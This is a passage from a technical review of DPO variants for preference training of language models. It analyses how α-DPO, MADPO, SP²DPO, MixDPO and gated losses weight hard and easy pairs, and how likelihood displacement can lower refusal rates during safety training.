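The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats the bracket as a constant when differentiating the loss. The gradient weight is βσ(γ + αM* − βm). At the first step, M is zero for every pair, so its standard deviation is also zero and M* is undefined. An implementation has to handle that case separately.

#### Which pairs get the higher target

The sign in front of αM* determines which pairs get higher targets. M* is negative for a pair whose gap has grown less than average, so its target falls below γ, while a pair whose gap has grown more than average gets a target above γ. For one Llama 3 model, Wu and colleagues used β = 2.5, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.2. With these values, the target is 0.2 for a pair two standard deviations below the average and 1.0 for a pair two standard deviations above it. If both pairs have an implicit reward margin of 1, the factor in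 the gradient weight is 0.31 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

The appendix confirms that this is deliberate, though one might expect a method that adapts to difficulty to do the reverse. Wu and colleagues worry that SimPO gives more weight to a pair when the model's reward estimate is wrong, and they want to increase the weight when the estimate is accurate. The rule makes sense if lagging pairs are often mislabelled, but it also gives less gradient to correctly labelled refusals that the model has failed to learn.

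There is one kind of hard pair that the rule favours. Without the standardising and averaging steps, one can write the expression inside the sigmoid as

β[(1 − α)P + αR] − γ

where P is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and R is the same difference under the reference model. DPO has β(P − R), so α-DPO brings the reference model back with the opposite sign. Take two pairs that the policy currently ranks equally badly. The one that the reference model opposed more strongly has moved further, so it gets the higher target. DPO would give it the smaller weight, which is the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues described.

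The same expression contradicts the paper's claim that setting α = 1 makes the method consistent with DPO. At α = 1, P drops out of the expression, and the weight on a pair stays constant however well the policy learns it.

These adjustments matter little for the refusal pair. Once the harmful answer has fallen to −1.1 per token, βm is −4.75 and the factor is 0.995 with the plain target of 0.6. If the pair's gap of 30 puts it one standard deviation above the average, its target rises to 0.8 and the factor to 0.996. SimPO's averages already keep the gradient from vanishing, and an adjustment of this size mainly affects pairs near their target.

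#### Results and ablations

Wu and colleagues tested α-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after training it on the same kind of data as SimPO. The figures are length-corrected win rates in percent. The v0.2 setting uses a stronger reward model to label the data.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3 v0.2, 8B | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
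| Gemma 2, 9B | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

The paper reports an average lead of 3 points over the best baseline, but these figures average 2.25. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, α-DPO's raw win rate was 0.7 to 3.0 points higher than SimPO's. α-DPO still beat SimPO by 1.5 to 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 when log-probabilities were not averaged.

Those runs also make the case for averaging less clear. On Mistral, SimPO scored 30.5% without averaging and 30.2% with it, whereas Meng and colleagues found that removing it lowered the score from 32.1% to 19.1% on a model of the same type. Wu and colleagues tuned their settings separately, so an unsuitable β may partly explain the earlier drop.

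Removing the stop-gradient cut the win rate on Llama 3 v0.2 from 58.7% to 2.7%, and on Mistral from 32.3% to 27.2%. A likely reason is that the target rises with the pair's own gap. If gradients flow through the target, the model can lower the target, and so the loss, by shrinking the gap. The strength of this incentive is α divided by the standard deviation of M, so it is strongest early in training, when M varies little between pairs.

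Two other ablations test the direction of the adjustment. In one, Wu and colleagues replaced the policy-to-reference ratio with π_ref alone, which raises the target for pairs the reference model ranks correctly. In the other, they used 1/π_ref, which raises it for pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. On Llama 3 v0.2, both versions scored 56.3%, slightly above SimPO. On Mistral, the 1/π_ref version scored 32.2%, almost level with the full method, and the π_ref version scored 28.6%. The Mistral result suggests that raising the target for pairs the reference model ranks wrongly can help, although a result from one model is weak evidence.

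Wu and colleagues also argue that their target approximates a term in token-level DPO that controls the KL divergence from the reference model. This approximation is a large simplification, because it replaces an average over all the tokens the reference model might produce with the single token that appears in the response. Their measurements are more persuasive, since KL stayed level or fell slightly as α increased, and performance declined only modestly at the checkpoints with the highest KL.

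### MADPO: weighting the loss by a reward model's margin

For MADPO, Rho first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference data and uses it, rather than the policy, to measure how hard each pair is. The reward-model margin h is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and it stays fixed while the policy trains. Pairs with |h| below a threshold T count as hard, and the rest count as easy.

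A coefficient c turns the margin into a level of amplification:

c(|h|) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / [1 + ((c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)) · exp(λ(|h| − T))]

The amplifier c_max is greater than 1 and applies near h = 0. The dampener c_min lies between 0 and 1 and applies to very large margins. At the threshold, c is exactly 1, and λ sets how abruptly it changes there. The weight on the loss is

w = σ(c · h) / σ(h) if h > −T, and w = 1 otherwise

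and the loss for the pair is −w · log σ(βΔ). Since w stands outside the sigmoid, it leaves the saturation point where DPO puts it.

#### What the weight does to individual pairs

The next table uses c_max = 4 and T = 7, the values from one of Rho's experiments, with c_min = 0 and λ = 1 for simplicity.

| Reward-model margin h | Coefficient c | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | not used | 1 |
| −5 | 2.85 | 0.0001 |
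| −2 | 3.92 | 0.003 |
| −1 | 3.97 | 0.07 |
| −0.5 | 3.98 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 3.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.98 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The amplification is modest. The weight peaks at about 1.42 with c_max = 4 and stays below 2 under any settings. A pair whose two responses receive equal scores from the reward model gets no amplification. The dampening is also limited, since a pair with a positive margin always keeps more than half of its DPO weight.

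The large effect is on pairs where the reward model mildly disagrees with the label. At h = −2, the weight is 0.003, so the pair has almost no influence on training. At h = −7 and below, where the disagreement is strong, the weight returns to 1. Rho added this cut-off because the ratio would otherwise grow too large, reaching about 7,500 at h = −10. But this treats suspected labelling errors oddly, because MADPO nearly ignores a label when the reward model mildly disagrees with it, yet gives the label full DPO weight when the reward model puts its probability near zero.

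#### The effective target

Rho's central proposition is that the optimal policy has βΔ = c · h, so the target margin for a hard pair is larger than its reward-model margin, h. The proof assumes that annotators may label the same two responses either way. If h = 0.5, 62% of annotators prefer response A. Labels that favor A get a weight of 1.41, and labels that favor B get 0.32. After weighting, the shares are 88% for A and 12% for B. The log-odds of 88% is about 2, which is four times the original margin.

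Most datasets have only one label for each pair of responses. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever the weight, so there is no finite target. The proposition can still roughly describe training if the model generalises across similar pairs with conflicting labels.

The proposition also fails for easy pairs, where the cut-off at −T breaks the symmetry that the proof needs. Rho's derivation for that case gives an optimal margin of log[σ(c · h)/σ(−h)]. At h = 10, this margin is 9.58, compared with 10 under ordinary DPO and 0.65 under the proposition. The dampener cannot lower the target by more than log 2, or about 0.69, so it restrains easy pairs only weakly.

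Rho proves further guarantees of stability. The gradient with respect to Δ is at most β times the maximum weight, and the curvature is at most β²/4 times that weight. An error in the reward model changes the loss on any pair by a limited amount, which shrinks as the reward model is trained on more data. This last guarantee assumes that the true preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model that the reward model can represent. It covers random error in estimating those preferences, but not systematic bias among annotators towards the wrong response.

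#### The summarisation experiments

Rho trained the models on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries, each with a recorded confidence score. Besides the comparisons with DPO and β-DPO, Rho measured two partial versions of MADPO against the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The scores are wins minus losses, in percentage points, across sampling temperatures.

| Method | Net win rate over the untrained model |
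|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 |
| Dampening only | 48.3 to 52.4 |
| Amplification only | 80.0 to 83.0 |

The full method roughly tied with amplification alone at most temperatures and beat it by 5.2 points when the model always chose the most probable token. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle pairs brings most of the benefit.

The weights suggest another explanation. The amplification-only version keeps the ordinary weight when |h| ≥ T and applies the formula when |h| < T, including when h is negative. It therefore raises some weights by up to about half and cuts others to almost nothing. Nearly removing doubtful labels is by far the larger change, and it should help most on a noisy set of human comparisons. The ablation does not separate the two effects, so it cannot show that hard pairs needed more gradient.

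Performance was also sensitive to the settings. With β fixed at 0.1, the net win rate rose from about 39% at c_max = 2 to 58.7% at c_max = 6. Even 58.7% was well below the 80% or more in the ablation, for which Rho had tuned β and the other settings.

In a separate stress test, Rho reversed the labels on 30% of the data, choosing pairs with large margins, and turned off gradient clipping. The gradient norm rose by orders of magnitude without the cut-off at −T, but stayed close to DPO's when the cut-off was used. This confirms that the cut-off prevents the gradient from exploding. The experiment did not test whether the model learned from the reversed labels, which kept their full DPO weight.

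When the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer, a competent reward model should give the pair a large positive margin. MADPO would then treat the pair as easy and reduce its weight, to 66% of DPO's in the example above. At a gap of 30, the weight would be 0.0031 instead of 0.0047, no matter how likely the policy still is to write the harmful answer.

### SP²DPO: a β chosen from the meaning of the pair

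He and colleagues want clear safety or factual errors to shape training more than differences of style. They ask language models to judge each pair before training starts. Every judgement contains a category such as safety, factuality or style, a magnitude between 0 and 1 for the difference, and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the label is right. The pair's score S is the magnitude times the confidence, and β follows from it:

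β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 · S

The default version queries three models, Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, with three prompts each. One prompt is conservative about risk, one focuses on usefulness, and one focuses on comparative judgements. The method takes the median of each model's ratings across the prompts, then the mean across the models. The pair's category does not enter the formula, so a safety pair gets a high β only if the models rate the difference as large and the label as reliable.

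If the refusal pair has a magnitude of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.95, then S = 0.855 and β is about 0.26. A pair whose responses differ slightly in style, with S = 0.1, gets a β of 0.057.

| Pair | Weight at Δ = 0 | Weight at Δ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal pair, β = 0.26 | 0.130 | 0.0001 |
| Style pair, β = 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.0087 |

The refusal pair starts with more than four times the weight of the style pair, as He and colleagues intended. But it loses this advantage at a gap of about 9, which it reaches when the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by only 0.03 per token. At a gap of 30, the style pair has over 80 times as much weight. Kruzhilov's stopping formula, with the tolerance from his HelpSteer3 runs, would also stop the refusal pair earlier, at a gap of about 23, compared with about 80 for the style pair.

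He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger β causes faster saturation at large margins, but they suggest a higher maximum β for safety pairs as future work. That would make the first updates stronger but end them sooner. An offset or an outer weight tied to S would serve their aim better, since neither makes the update fade faster.

They trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and compared SP²DPO with DPO at the best of three fixed values of β. They also ran a control that drew each pair's β at random between 0.03 and 0.3. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

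| Model | Random β | DPO, best β | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral, 7B | not reported | 32.57 | not reported | 31.23 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default version trailed tuned DPO on all three models where both have results. The best version beat tuned DPO on two of the four models, but He and colleagues chose it using its score on the same benchmark. The method offers results close to those of tuned DPO without a search over β for each new model.

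The default scored between 0.8 and 2.2 points higher than random values of β, so the judgements seem to carry some information. The control is imperfect because the two sets of β may have different averages. Shuffling the judged values among the pairs would have kept the average the same and isolated the effect of the judgements.

AlpacaEval 2 does not systematically test safety, and He and colleagues state that claims about safety would need dedicated evaluations. The results therefore do not show whether the larger initial push on safety pairs outweighs the earlier fade.

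### Should hard pairs get more gradient?

Rho recommends learning more aggressively from pairs with a small margin. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, found that DPO does badly on such pairs. They measured a pair's difficulty by the difference between the ratings language models gave its two responses. In about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, the ratings differ by less than one point.

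Pang and colleagues split the dataset into three levels of difficulty, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each sample with DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the pairs became harder. Training on the hard pairs was also slower and left a smaller reward margin between the responses. They suspect that near-identical responses give unstable gradients and can cause likelihood displacement.

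Their method, MixDPO, keeps the hard pairs but changes what the model learns from them. It first applies DPO to the easier pairs, from the largest rating difference to the smallest. Then it uses the 7,387 pairs with a difference below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone:

L = −(1/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x)

This loss doesn't saturate as the gap between the responses grows, because it doesn't depend on the rejected response. Pang and colleagues report better results with this second stage than from discarding the hard pairs, and an improvement over DPO on three benchmarks. They also think the supervised stage counteracts a drift towards long answers. That makes the cause of the improvement harder to identify, since further training on any good responses of moderate length might have helped.

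Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, tried the opposite approach of concentrating training on hard pairs by cutting off the easy ones. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters. One of their losses subtracts a constant d from the DPO loss and sets any negative result to zero:

L = max(0, −log σ(βΔ) − d)

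(The full version adds a small term for labels that may be wrong.) A pair drops out of training once its DPO loss falls below d. With d = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the cutoff is a gap of 22.5, so the refusal pair would get no gradient at a gap of 30. The choice of d needs care because every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, and a d above that would stop training before the first step.

The other variants used a hinge loss. One of them is based on APO, which pushes the chosen and rejected responses separately. The win rates come from an older version of AlpacaEval.

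| Method | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.92 | 16.39 |
| DPO | 34.41 | 15.02 |
| DPO loss with cut-off | 31.11 | 13.91 |
| DPO with hinge | 34.60 | 16.37 |
| APO | 34.02 | 15.68 |
| APO with hinge | 36.02 | 17.07 |

The truncated DPO loss came last and fell below the untrained model, but the hinge version of APO came first. The standard deviation was around 1.7 points, so neither ranking is reliable. The evidence that cut-offs leave too little gradient for training also depends on β. Yao and colleagues saw gradients run out after a few iterations when β was 1.0 or higher. At β = 0.1, which they used for the winning run, most examples never passed the margin, so the hinge removed almost nothing and its success cannot show that dropping easy pairs helps.

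#### Noisy labels

The weights show that Rho disagrees with Pang and colleagues less than their recommendations suggest. Nearly equal responses are easy to mislabel, and both methods reduce the damage from mislabeling. MADPO nearly removes the pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response slightly higher. With a reward-model margin of 0.5, it cuts the minority labels' share of the weight from 38% to 12%. MixDPO removes the push against the rejected response, so choosing the slightly worse of two good answers does little harm.

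This reasoning does not carry over to safety data. If an annotator mistakenly chose a harmful answer, supervised fine-tuning would train the model to write it. Such a pair could end up in the supervised stage if the two responses had similar ratings for general quality. On safety data, MADPO's reward model may repeat labeling errors because it learned from the same labels it is supposed to check. Discarding hard pairs is not clearly a solution either, since Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this harmed DPO's performance on tests of trustworthiness.

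#### Model size

Model size cannot explain why Rho's results differ from those of Pang and colleagues, since both used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It may explain the results of Yao and colleagues, who say their model rarely reached the margin because its capacity was limited. The β-DPO experiments also suggest that capacity matters, since smaller models did best with more of the data filtered out. Stopping at a target did not harm the 8-billion-parameter model in *ξ-DPO*. But the two studies also differ in loss and data, and only a test of one loss across several model sizes could isolate the effect of size.

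#### The measure of difficulty

The methods differ most in which pairs count as hard. The table shows how five of them would treat the refusal pair after the harmful answer has fallen from −1.0 to −1.1 per token. It uses the settings from the examples above, with β = 0.1 for MADPO, MixDPO and the truncated loss. The last column gives the pair's gradient weight as a share of its weight at the start.

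| Method | Measure of difficulty | Treatment of the pair | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPO | Movement from the reference model | Slightly higher target | almost 100% |
| MADPO | Reward-model margin | Reduced weight throughout | 9% |
| SP²DPO | Language models' judgement | High β | 0.1% |
| MixDPO | Difference in ratings | Ordinary DPO | 9% |
| Truncated DPO loss | Current DPO loss | Dropped | 0% |

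When a pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, the three methods that rely on an outside judgement of quality classify it as easy or clear because the difference is obvious. The truncated loss treats the pair as learned because the gap is large. Only α-DPO keeps the gradient, through the average log-probability it takes from SimPO.

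## Why a strong gradient can still make the safe response less likely

β, target margins and pair weights change how far a preference pair moves the model and leave the direction of the move unchanged. A step in that direction widens the gap between the two responses, but it can do so while making both less likely.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 20. Then

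Δ = −5 − (−20) = 15

With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, just as it would if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 15 and the rejected response's had stayed the same. But the chosen response, which may be a refusal, is now about 150 times less probable than before, and the loss does not show this.

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so when the chosen response becomes less likely, others must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, such as a differently worded refusal, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

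### When the chosen response falls

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and let η be the learning rate. A small gradient step on one pair then has these effects:

change in log π(y_w | x) ≈ η · weight · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l | x) ≈ η · weight · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

change in Δ ≈ η · weight · ‖g_w − g_l‖²

The inner product g_w · g_l measures how much a step that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. The gap Δ widens or stays the same, but the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w · g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². The gradient weight multiplies this change by a positive number, so on a single pair β, γ and pair weights affect how fast the chosen response's probability falls but can't reverse the fall.

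The condition also means that the cosine of the angle between the two gradients must exceed ‖g_w‖ / ‖g_l‖. If the gradients are equally long, this ratio is 1, which a cosine cannot exceed, so the chosen response cannot become less likely. The table uses ‖g_w‖ = 1 and omits the common factor η · weight.

| Cosine | Length of g_l | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.64 | −1.08 | +1.72 |
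| 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.08 | −0.36 | +0.28 |
| 0.3 | 1.87 | +0.44 | −2.94 | +3.38 |
| 0.8 | 1.87 | −0.50 | −2.00 | +1.50 |

The last row has the same proportions as the opening example. The chosen response is most likely to lose probability when the two responses are nearly identical, because their gradients then point almost the same way and g_l only needs to be slightly longer. The gap between the two responses also widens slowly, which delays saturation. If the proportions in the second row held throughout training, the chosen response's log-probability would have fallen by 8.6 by the time the gap reached 30.

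A long rejected response tends to have a large gradient, because the gradient is a sum over tokens. In the refusal example, the rejected response has 300 tokens and the refusal has 20. If all token gradients within a response were equally large and at right angles, g_l would be about 3.9 times as large as g_w. A cosine above 0.26 between g_w and g_l would then make the refusal less likely under DPO.

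Under SimPO's averaging, the chosen response becomes less likely only if g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖² times |y_l| / |y_w|. For the refusal pair, the inner product would have to exceed 15‖g_w‖², which is impossible under the same assumptions. But SimPO can make the safe response less likely when it is the longer one. With a 200-token explanation and a 40-token harmful instruction, DPO could not make the explanation less likely under these assumptions, but SimPO would if the cosine between the two gradients were above 0.45.

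These formulas describe each pair in isolation. In a batch, each pair can also change the probability of every other pair's chosen response, in proportion to its own gradient weight. β and γ change these weights, so they can affect whether a chosen response becomes more or less likely.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues first showed displacement with single-token responses, training three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

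Their explanation concerns the output vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. Training on a pair moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so much of their shared meaning cancels in the difference, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the internal vector from which the model predicts the next token. If H_w and H_l are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, then

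CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but computing it takes only one forward pass over the data. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score and trained a model on each group. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits between the two responses in a pair did not predict the effect. The relevant similarity is between the model's internal representations of the responses, so a developer can't reliably find the pairs that cause the drop by looking for similar wording.

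The safety experiment used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. DPO training on these pairs had only one purpose, to make the models refuse, but it had the opposite effect:

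| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These are rates on the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training pushed the models away from one refusal and towards another. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped as they had with the full data. These results therefore don't show that contrasting refusals with harmful answers lowers refusal rates.

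Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. DPO also caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labeled responses from various models. Displacement is therefore most likely when developers sample both responses from an already safe model, because most of the resulting pairs are two refusals.

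### How general the effect is

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that describe DPO driving the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen log-probability rose slowly before declining, while the rejected one fell throughout, so a check early in training would have missed the problem.

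*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined a single gradient step. With an independent pair, the step raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and hardly affected unrelated text, but it also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. The paper suggests that this side effect could cause displacement. This would fit the inner-product condition, because lowering the probability of one refusal would also lower the probability of others.

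The strength of the effect varies greatly across models and datasets. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained four models with DPO on Anthropic's HH data. The mean chosen log-probability fell by 11.90 for Pythia-410M and by 6.24 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, which is about the same size as the Qwen model. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen log-probability rose by 1.13. None of these later experiments repeated the refusal test.

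Mouiche and Bahi attribute the drop in the safe response's probability to a "squeezing effect". A softmax turns a model's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so pushing down an already improbable response can shift probability to the most likely output and away from everything else. They demonstrate this in a simple classifier with fixed input features, but apply only the downward push. Razin and colleagues proved that when a fixed-feature model is trained on single-token responses with both this push and an upward push on the chosen response, the chosen response's probability cannot fall. The classifier therefore omits an important part of real training, which also changes the features. Multi-token responses differ too, because the two pushes act in different contexts after the first token where the responses diverge.

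### Damping the push against the rejected response

If displacement comes from the rejected side of the update, weakening that side should reduce it. Write a_w and a_l for the amounts by which the policy has raised the chosen and rejected log-probabilities relative to the reference model, so that Δ = a_w − a_l. Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, multiplies a_l by a gate G between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β[a_w − G · a_l])

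G = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives the tokens of the rejected response. When s is well above 0.1, G is close to 1 and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. As the response becomes improbable, G falls towards a minimum of 0.007. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005, which raises the minimum to about 0.44. Training treats G as a constant when computing gradients.

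The chosen response's log-probability now changes by η · weight · (‖g_w‖² − G · g_w · g_l). With G = 0.5, the change in the last row of the earlier table goes from −0.50 to +0.25. The gate also slows saturation, because a fall in the rejected response's log-probability adds less to the implicit reward margin.

Mouiche and Bahi tested this on Pythia-410M with about 5,000 HH pairs over five epochs. The table gives mean changes in log-probability on held-out data. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected term by one number for the whole dataset, and Cal-DPO adds terms that pull each response's reward towards a fixed value.

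| Method | Gap | Chosen | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gate-DPO reached the same gap as IPO, but its chosen responses became more likely. Both versions of the gate also made the chosen responses more likely for all four models on both datasets. The exact sizes of these changes are less certain. A sensitivity test in the same paper, supposedly with the same model, data and training budget, gives −4.84 for DPO and +3.50 for the geometric-mean gate.

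#### Measured saturation

Mouiche and Bahi also measured how saturated DPO becomes in practice by averaging the gradient weight over held-out pairs at different points during the first 4,500 training examples. The table shows how much this average fell on HH.

| Model | DPO | Gate-DPO, geometric mean | Gate-DPO, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 43.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-0.5B | 46.9% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
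| Qwen1.5-7B | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

On UltraFeedback, the gate slowed the fall for three of the four models and sped it up for LLaMA-7B. Under DPO, the average weight on HH was still more than half its starting value on every model. An average can hide individual pairs that have stopped contributing, but these figures do not suggest that saturation had stopped training as a whole. Pythia-410M showed severe displacement while much of its gradient remained, so a large remaining gradient is not evidence that refusals are safe from displacement.

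#### The gate on safety data

A weaker push against the rejected response can let a harmful answer become more likely. With G = 0.5, the values in the second row of the earlier table change from −0.08 and −0.36 to +0.46 and +0.36, so both responses become more likely. Mouiche and Bahi saw this on LLaMA-7B after extra supervised training. The mean rejected log-probability rose by 0.15 under DPO and by 2.17 with the percentile gate. They explain that the push towards the chosen response also raises the probability of the rejected one. This is harmless when the two responses are phrasings of the same refusal, but it could be dangerous when the rejected one is a partly compliant answer.

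The geometric-mean gate would also barely affect the refusal pair when DPO's factor has dropped to 0.047, because a typical token of the harmful answer still has a probability of 33% at that point and G is practically 1. The percentile gate could help if at least a tenth of the harmful answer's tokens were very unlikely. At that gate's floor of 44%, the factor would be 0.21 instead of 0.047.

Mouiche and Bahi leave the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work. In their only test of generated text, judge models compared responses to 30 prompts and chose the one closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated models won 52.0% to 68.7% of the comparisons, but both kinds of model often produced repetitive or incoherent text. *ACPO* (2026) also scales down the rejected term, in models that handle both images and text.

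### A fixed multiplier on the rejected term

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, analyse a simpler version in which the multiplier is the same for every pair. Readers should beware of the notation. The paper calls this multiplier γ and writes SimPO's target margin as μ. A γ of 0.5 there means half as much weight on the rejected log-ratio, and has nothing to do with a target margin of 0.5. To keep the two apart, ρ stands for the multiplier here:

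L = −log σ(β[a_w − ρ · a_l])

With ρ = 1 this is DPO, and with ρ = 0 the loss doesn't push against the rejected response. The chosen response's probability falls if ρ · g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², so a smaller ρ makes this displacement less likely.

Xu and colleagues are mainly interested in how pairs affect one another. They show that the gap of pair j changes at a rate proportional to

Σ_i σ(−βΔ_ρ,i) · (v_j · w_i)

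where Δ_ρ,i is the bracketed quantity in the loss for pair i, w_i is its gradient, and v_j is the gradient of pair j's own gap. Saturated pairs add almost nothing, so the pairs with small or negative values of Δ_ρ,i dominate the sum. Xu and colleagues call this gradient concentration on hard examples. A larger ρ speeds it up, because the fall of a rejected response then counts for more and pairs saturate sooner.

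Concentrating on hard pairs is useful when what the model learns from them also helps with the others. If v_j · w_i is negative, however, training on hard pair i narrows the gap of pair j. The gap of a refusal pair that the model has already learned could shrink considerably before the pair's own gradient became large enough to counteract the change. This favours a target margin, which makes that gradient large enough sooner.

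The experiments tested several values of ρ on mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The accuracy below is the share of 50 tracked training pairs in which the model gave the correct solution the higher probability, averaged over the available seeds. A collapse means that a pair's gap rose above 100 and later fell back below it. The collapse counts come from a single run.

| ρ | Mean accuracy | Pairs that collapsed |
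|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 1 of 50 |
| 0.25 | 91% | 47 of 50 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 9 of 50 |
| 0.75 | 87% | 42 of 50 |
| 1 | 89% | 4 of 50 |

Some push against the rejected response clearly helped, but the rest of the pattern is hard to explain. Xu and colleagues say that collapses were most common at ρ values of 0.7 to 0.8, but their figures show the most collapses at 0.25. At ρ = 1, accuracy ranged from 82% to 98% across seeds. On three other models, accuracy fell steadily as ρ rose from 0.25 to 1, which is better evidence that the full push against rejected responses can hurt accuracy.

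None of this measures whether chosen responses became less likely. The underlying theory allows only two responses, so one must become more likely when the other becomes less likely, and displacement cannot occur. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². Their experiments cover mathematics, code and general chat, but not safety.

### Adding a likelihood term

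An older remedy adds supervised training on the chosen response to the preference loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ) − λ log π(y_w | x)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the added term. Razin and colleagues show that it contributes λ‖g_w‖² to the rate at which the chosen log-probability changes, which is never negative. The chosen response now falls only if

weight · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_w‖²) > λ‖g_w‖²

The λ needed to prevent the fall depends on the gradient weight. In the last row of the earlier table, the bracket on the left is 0.5, so at DPO's starting weight of 0.05, λ must exceed 0.025. An offset of 2 inside the loss raises the starting weight to 0.088 and the threshold for λ to 0.044. A developer who adds a target margin may therefore also need a stronger likelihood term. As the pair saturates, the preference part of the gradient shrinks and the likelihood part becomes the larger of the two.

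In the SORRY-Bench experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES score raised the refusal rate further. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the probability of the chosen response falls below its starting value. The timing of supervised training also seems to matter. When Mouiche and Bahi added more of it before DPO instead of during it, the chosen responses of Pythia-410M still fell by 12.20.

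### Does a larger target margin prolong the fall?

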